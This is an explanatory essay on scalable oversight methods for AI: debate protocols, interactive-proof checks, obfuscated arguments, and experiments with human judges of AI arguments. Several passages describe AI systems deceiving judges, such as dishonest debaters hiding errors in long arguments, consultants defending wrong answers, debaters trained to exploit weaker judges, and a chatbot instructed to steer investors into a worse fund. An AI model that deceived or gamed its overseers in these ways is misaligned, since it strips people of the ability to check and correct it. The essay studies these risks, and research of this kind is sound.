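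In theory, debate between perfect players could answer any question in PSPACE, a class that includes problems that would take a computer far too long to solve directly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge would need to inspect very little of the debate, because the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Real judges are less dependable, and Irving and colleagues worried that they might accept a false statement because they already believed it, or fail to follow steps that contain unfamiliar concepts. A debate also follows one line of argument, while a decision about a knee operation may depend on several kinds of weak evidence together.

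A person can also break a claim into parts that are easier to check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a version called factored cognition, in which someone splits a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. That person has to judge every part and notice if the parts don't add up to the whole. For the knee patient, "the operation will probably help" might become three claims: her meniscus is torn, the tear is causing her pain, and people with such pain recover better after surgery than after exercise. She can compare the first with her scan report and perhaps look up the third. She can't check the second, but she knows to ask her surgeon about it.

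### Testing a method while experts hold the answers

Researchers can't tell whether these methods work unless somebody knows the right answers. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, which uses tasks that specialists can do but that neither non-experts nor the AI can do reliably alone. Non-experts work on a task with the AI using the method being tested, without help from specialists. The specialists then judge the results, and the researchers improve the method and try again.

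*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, reports an early experiment of this kind. People answered two sets of hard multiple-choice questions after just chatting with a language model. This worked imperfectly, but better than the researchers had expected, and newer models have long since surpassed the one they used. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots had a similar design, but its conversations didn't help. Sandwiching can't directly show whether a method would still work on questions that no specialist can answer, which is where people will need it most.

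### Catching a stronger prover with random checks

Computer scientists have studied a related problem since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a much more powerful prover, choosing questions that will probably expose a false claim, whatever the prover replies.

Suppose an AI system multiplies two large tables of numbers (matrices). A checker can test the result without knowing how the system got it or repeating the whole calculation. The checker picks some columns of the result at random, adds them together, and works out from the original tables what the sum should be. If any number in the result is wrong, the two sums will differ at least half the time. A wrong result has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing ten such tests, each with fresh random choices.

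A computer carries out such tests correctly every time, but people don't. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for this with two numbers for each round of checking. The first, q, is the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim. The second, c, is the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. She catches a false claim whenever she does the check properly and the check exposes the error, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). A false claim therefore passes one round with a probability of at most:

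1 − c(1 − q)

If she accepts a claim only after it has passed n checks, the probability that she accepts a false one is at most the product of these terms:

[1 − c₁(1 − q₁)] × [1 − c₂(1 − q₂)] × … × [1 − cₙ(1 − qₙ)]

True claims can fail too, because the AI may give an inadequate answer or the person may make a mistake. If a is the lowest chance that an honest AI answers adequately, she accepts a true claim with a probability of at least:

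a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × aₙcₙ

The table shows both bounds when checks expose a false claim half the time (q = 0.5) and the AI always answers adequately (a = 1).

| Checks passed | False claim accepted, at most (c = 0.9) | True claim accepted, at least (c = 0.9) | False claim accepted, at most (c = 0.98) | True claim accepted, at least (c = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 90.0% | 51.0% | 98.0% |
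| 3 | 16.6% | 72.9% | 13.3% | 94.1% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 59.0% | 3.5% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 34.9% | 0.1% | 81.7% |

Someone who gets one check in ten wrong can still catch nearly all false claims, but she may reject many true ones, since one failed check ends the review. She could reject fewer than this suggests, because some mistakes will let a true claim pass. Longer reviews also tire people, so c may fall as n rises.

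The strength of each check matters even more. In another example from the paper, an AI system claims that a conference schedule meets all 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two talks at once. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, a random check finds the problem one time in 100. With c = 0.9, the organiser would need 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, so she would do better to go through the whole list once.

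### When the person repeats a mistake

Extra checks add little protection if the person keeps making the same mistake. The bound holds only if c is right at every point in the review, not just on average. This must be true whatever has happened before, including errors that nobody noticed.

Suppose nine people in ten always perform the check correctly, while the tenth misunderstands it and passes every claim. Average accuracy is 90% in every round, as in the left half of the table. But after five rounds, the group may accept 0.9 × 0.5⁵ + 0.1 = 12.8% of false claims instead of 5.0%. After ten rounds, the figure is 10.1% instead of 0.3%. It never falls below 10%, because c is zero for the tenth person and the bound therefore doesn't limit how many false claims that person accepts.

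Lay readers can easily make this kind of mistake. A patient who thinks "consistent with a tumour" means the scan proves a tumour will accept every passage that uses the phrase, so giving her more passages won't help. A second reader might help, unless he shares the misunderstanding. An AI system could also present accurate information in a way that makes mistakes more likely, and c has to allow for that.

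Nobody has measured c for checks like these. Zhang and colleagues did not test people, and their examples use assumed values. In one example, five small checks meet error targets that a single complete check misses. But the complete check would also meet those targets if it were half as demanding as assumed.

In simulations, one AI model questioned another without any prescribed checks. When Sonnet 4.6 was told to defend wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, Haiku 4.5 accepted only 6% to 9% of them. In a separate test on a harder exam, Sonnet gave its own answers, and Haiku accepted 32.1% of the wrong ones and 25.0% of the right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better at telling right from wrong when it questioned GPT-5.5 on the same exam, accepting 36.9% of the wrong answers and 73.5% of the right ones. Asking questions may not help a questioner who can't evaluate the replies.

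### Arguments too long to search

Debate would fail if a liar could make an argument that an honest opponent couldn't refute. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that this happens in debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, even when both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong. They call this an obfuscated argument.

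The simplest example involves a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest system can still claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. The test implies that at least one of the claims about the ranges is false, but the opponent can't identify which without finding a factor, which is impractical for numbers of that size.

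A judge might find that argument suspicious, but Barnes and Christiano couldn't find a reliable way to tell the physics arguments from honest ones. To build a dishonest argument, the debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the argument is likely to rest on several plausible falsehoods, and the debater doesn't need to know which claims are false.

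Suppose the finished argument has 100 steps and one of them is false. An honest opponent can only object that each step has about a 1% chance of being wrong. But a dishonest opponent can make the same objection to a correct argument with 100 steps. A judge who checks five steps will usually find nothing wrong in either argument, and she would have to check nearly all the steps to tell the two apart.

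Honest systems may have to use such long arguments because experts often know things for reasons that a lay person can't follow. A surgeon may recognise from experience that a tear is harmless, but she would need many more steps to prove it to a patient, and might not notice a mistake in one of them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may be unable to write out every step for a person to check, because the full argument may be far too long to produce even when the system's own calculation is short.

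### Making the prover find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a reply that changes who has to find the error. One system, the prover, defends a claim. The other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each part is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover splits the claim into a few smaller ones.
2. The estimator gives probabilities that they are true.
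3. The prover picks one whose probability it considers wrong, and states whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns points when the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent with each other or with the person's final judgment, and loses points if it named the wrong direction for the error. Larger errors are worth more points. In the argument with 100 steps, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know which step is false either, so it will almost certainly pick a true one, and the estimator will be off by only one percentage point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding an error where neither side can find it.

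The same tactic can defeat a correct argument, though. If the conclusion needs all 100 steps, a dishonest estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being right and still claim that the conclusion is false, because the 1% chances of error could add up to certainty that one step is wrong. An honest prover can show only that each estimate was slightly too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for honest provers only when the argument is stable, meaning that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some small number ρ.

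They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion is wrong is at most 4%. For the argument with 100 steps, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion wrong every time.

This protocol errs on the side of safety by rejecting fragile arguments even when they are correct. Its guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, but not necessarily for each one. Each split can have only a few parts, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of parts. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

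In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that works for the same kind of argument and gives a guarantee for each question. The opponent can either challenge one part of the argument or win the debate by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a system falsely claims that most papers in a field support a finding, and puts the share at two-thirds. At least a quarter of the papers it counts as support must then be misrepresented or wrong. Checking one of those supporting papers at random exposes the false claim at least 25% of the time, and checking ten exposes it about 94% of the time. If the system instead claims 50 papers out of 99, the opponent might have to check all 50 to find a bad one, but it can win by pointing out that a single bad paper could reverse the majority.

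Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses people only to judge individual questions. But like earlier theory on debate, their proof assumes those judgments are correct. If the person misjudges the last small claim, or everyone shares the same misconception about it, the guarantee no longer ensures that the answer is true.

Even perfect judges might not be enough, because most of this theory concerns answers that are hard to compute. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI's advantage over people probably lies more in facts it has learned from data. A model might have learned from a million patient records that people with a certain kind of tear rarely benefit from surgery, but have no step-by-step argument that the knee patient could check. She would have to judge the model by its track record.

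## What experiments with human judges of AI arguments have found

Researchers test whether debate works with human judges by having AI systems or other people argue over questions with known answers and counting how often the judges answer correctly.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first experiments, showing judges short arguments for competing answers to hard reading-comprehension questions. These short debates did not make judges more accurate, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

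### Questions about a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) changed the task so that judges needed the arguments. Each question was about a science fiction story that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Debaters could quote short excerpts, and the software marked genuine quotations. For comparison, judges in other sessions questioned a single consultant defending a randomly assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. Most of the 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team.

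When people did the arguing, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4, a 2023 model, did the arguing, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 seems to have been bad at deceiving judges. As a consultant defending a wrong answer, it fooled the judge 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. It also debated poorly, often repeating quotations it had already used.

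Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from a similar model, GPT-4 Turbo, by having it draft each argument 16 times and keeping the most persuasive draft. Their human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript.

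### Lacking the text and lacking the expertise

The judges in these two experiments had no access to the story, but they could have understood it. To take an invented example, if a debater quoted a line in which the captain admits to sinking the ship, any judge could see what it meant, and the software guaranteed that the line was in the story. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

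A quotation helps someone without expertise much less, since even the physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues often accepted passages that didn't settle the question. Elasky and colleagues also point out that debate's advantage on these reading questions weakens when the judge can see the passage. This suggests that some of the benefit came from debaters finding the relevant evidence, which is useful but might also be done by a good search tool.

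### Claims on which people already have a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which judges had strong opinions, COVID-19. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream and half with sceptical beliefs about it, to judge factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, argued both sides in debates and one randomly assigned side in consultancies. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

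Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with gains of about seven points in both the mainstream and sceptical groups. Consultancy barely changed overall accuracy (61.4% before and 60.0% after), but it lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to 56.0% and raised the sceptical group's from 59.3% to 64.3%.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges switched their answer about 60% of the time when the consultant contradicted their first one. Judges who had started with the right answer gave it up in about half of the sessions in which the consultant argued against it. The researchers suggest that people often resisted a consultant who disagreed with them, but these figures indicate that judges' prior beliefs gave them little protection from a one-sided argument.

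The same study also used AI models as judges. Copies of GPT-4o instructed to imitate particular participants, including their beliefs about COVID-19, were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. This doesn't show that the AI judges were better at weighing arguments, because GPT-4o may have learned many of the facts in training.

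In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested less familiar claims about ten scientific and technical developments, including nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. The arguments came from Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Each person judged one claim before and after reading a debate or questioning a consultant, without looking anything up. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate. It went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a consultant, so they must have accepted right and wrong arguments about equally often.

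The 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit of debate, because those 92 judges happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. Two other groups in the study also read debates and answered again before discussing the claims with anyone. Across all three groups, the accuracy of 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so ten points is a better estimate. That estimate is also firm, since 58 people corrected a wrong answer and only 25 abandoned a right one. The comparison with consultancy is less certain, because only 80 people had a consultant and the gap in final accuracy (58.6% with debate, 48.8% with consultancy) is about 1.6 standard errors.

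The design may also have made lies easier to spot. The researchers had each debater argue from a broad position to keep the two sides distinct. In the debate about American policy on supersonic flight, the dishonest side therefore had to deny that anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, which a judge who remembered Concorde could reject. A dishonest debater who could admit that Concorde flew might have been more convincing.

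Debate corrected some false beliefs but left many in place. In the first group of 92, judges who began with a false general belief about the subject improved from 20% correct to 44%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

### An adviser that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used a comparison closer to everyday life, called open consultancy, in which the AI gives the answer it prefers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The AI was right on 75% of them, and participants knew it was usually right but not always.

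In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Their final answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 71%, lower than if people had accepted the model's first answer every time.

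Each person had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 people answered theirs correctly. People therefore ended up with the model's wrong answers 62.5% of the time and its right answers about 82% of the time. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6, roughly what the best groups achieved in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues.

Reading both arguments did help people when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the difference was too large to attribute to chance, and people did not do correspondingly worse when the model was right. In 40 of the 72 successes, people had noticed contradictions in the model's replies, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, GPT-3.5 had switched to arguing for the right answer. Newer models will probably give people fewer such opportunities.

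The second study gave people much more time. It paid 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw an answer from GPT-4, and half also got GPT-4's list of things to check. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested checks would have helped.

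After researching GPT-4's answer, people were more confident in it than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what we already believe. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and someone who confirms those may come to trust the conclusion too. Paying a later group $15 for each right answer didn't remove the effect.

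That explanation is plausible, but the study didn't isolate the bias. Researchers could do that by having some people do their research before seeing the AI's answer. The closest comparison is a separate group of ten who used only web searches and never saw GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time, so GPT-4's help had no visible benefit, but seeing its answers first did no visible net harm. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main study.

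The choice of comparison explains much of the apparent conflict between these trials:

| Trial | Arguments for both answers | Argument for one answer | How often the single adviser was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people arguing | 84% | 74% | About half the time |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 arguing | 78% | 80% | About half the time |
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 78% | Half the time |
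| Rahman and colleagues | 70% | 60% | About half the time |
| Carro and colleagues, first debate group | 58% | 49% | About half the time |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 73% | 69% | 75% of the time |

An AI adviser that is wrong half the time lowers the score of anyone who tends to believe it. Michael and colleagues deliberately chose this setup to represent a worst case, in which training has taught an AI to sound truthful without being truthful. It is a fair test of resistance to deception, but it provides little evidence about whether debate improves on advice from an AI that is usually right.

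The COVID-19 trial contains enough detail to estimate the effect of a better adviser. People accepted about 84% of the consultant's right arguments and 63% of its wrong ones. In a debate, where both sides always got a hearing, they picked the true side 70% of the time. If those rates stayed the same and didn't depend on which side the AI itself would choose, people's accuracy would vary with the AI's own accuracy as follows:

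| | Accept every answer | Judge one-sided arguments | Judge debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right 50% of the time | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| AI right 70% of the time | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| AI right 90% of the time | 90% | 79% | 70% |
| Share of the AI's errors caught | 0% | 37% | 70% |

On these assumptions, people catch nearly twice the share of the AI's errors when they hear a debate as when they hear one side, so debate's benefit isn't only due to a weak comparison. But they also reject 30% of the AI's right answers after a debate, compared with 16% after hearing one side. Once the AI is right more than about 70% of the time, the extra right answers they reject outnumber the extra errors they catch. In reality, people who knew that an AI was usually right would probably accept more of its arguments, and an AI that chose its own side might make different mistakes from one that had to lie.

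Weak AI judges show a similar trade-off. Recchia and colleagues describe 2024 experiments by Zachary Kenton and colleagues in which debate had no consistent overall advantage over open consultancy. Judges did better with debate when the AI's preferred answer was wrong and worse when it was right. Debate beat open consultancy in some of the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, but the AI judges in those experiments could check the critic's objections.

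As of July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published trial in which people supervising a modern AI did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy. The October 2026 trial didn't test this, because its consultants also defended assigned answers rather than answers they chose. But it does show how hard open consultancy could be to beat. Before reading any arguments, five commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered about 85% to 93% of the trial's questions correctly. Someone who had asked one of them and believed the reply would have done far better than the people who read debates.

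In oversight, the kinds of errors judges make matter as well as their overall accuracy. Elasky and colleagues note that rewarding a wrong answer during training teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while failing to reward a right one only wastes a good example. A developer might therefore accept many false alarms to catch more errors. Similar caution may do much more harm to a patient who rejects three out of ten right answers about her symptoms.

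### From patients and investors to overseers

Only Recchia and colleagues used clinical or legal questions, and none of these trials used financial ones. The COVID-19 claims were about health, but not about anyone's treatment. Even the clinical and legal questions had two possible answers and included the relevant facts, whereas a patient or litigant has to work out which facts to mention. None of the trials tested a full debate about a diagnosis, a contract or an investment.

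The results still resemble those from everyday AI use. People with one AI adviser accepted most of its wrong answers, whether the subject was COVID-19, contract law or an exam problem. Seeing arguments for both sides helped when the AI was wrong, as in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues. Calling the task oversight therefore probably doesn't make people good judges by itself. But overseers can have several advantages that patients and investors usually lack.

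One option is to give the AI an opponent. A patient can ask a second chatbot to criticise the first one's answer, but she has to think of it, while a developer can make it happen every time. This may not cost much, because in experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a single independent criticism gave AI judges most of the benefit of debate, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Nobody has shown that this is also true of human judges.

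Overseers can also be trained. Khan and colleagues started with 30 judges, kept 21 based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions, and gave them five weeks of practice before the final test. The judges in the October 2026 trial had no training. This may partly explain the gap between 88% and 58%, but Khan's judges also had verified quotations and an easier kind of question. None of these trials compared trained and untrained judges on the same debates, so we don't know how much training adds.

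More time seems to help less than we might hope. The freelancers who spent 20 minutes on each question did no better than GPT-4 alone. Many patients have a stronger motive than these freelancers to get the answer right, but they rarely research 48 similar cases or learn afterwards how many they got wrong.

A developer can ask many people about the same answer, which could help more. If each judge is right 58.6% of the time and they err independently, a majority vote is right about 63% of the time with three judges and about 81% with 25. Carro and colleagues grouped their judges into threes after the fact, and the majority was right 62.5% of the time. When judges discussed the debate with each other, accuracy stayed at about 63% while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

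Adding judges makes the majority verdict less accurate if they share a misconception. The judges who began with a false general belief were right 44% of the time after the debate. If their errors were also independent, a majority vote among 25 of them would be right only about 29% of the time. A developer would need judges who don't all start with the same mistake, and may not know in advance which mistakes matter.

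Oversight can also be harder than everyday use, because training may optimise an AI against its judges. When Khan and colleagues selected consultants' arguments for persuasiveness, AI judges became less accurate, because the selection helped wrong consultants more than right ones. Selecting debaters' arguments in the same way made the judges more accurate. This is some of the best evidence for debate, but the judges were AIs, and choosing among drafts puts much less pressure on a judge than training does. Carro and colleagues cite later work in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

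Everyday users face this problem too. The fund chatbot that Greubel and colleagues tested had instructions to steer investors, and most of them chose the worse fund on its advice. But that was a small model following a short instruction. In the human trials of debate and consultancy, the AI also argued for its assigned side, and it had not been trained on those judges' decisions. People may do considerably worse against a system that has learned from thousands of earlier verdicts which false arguments they tend to accept.
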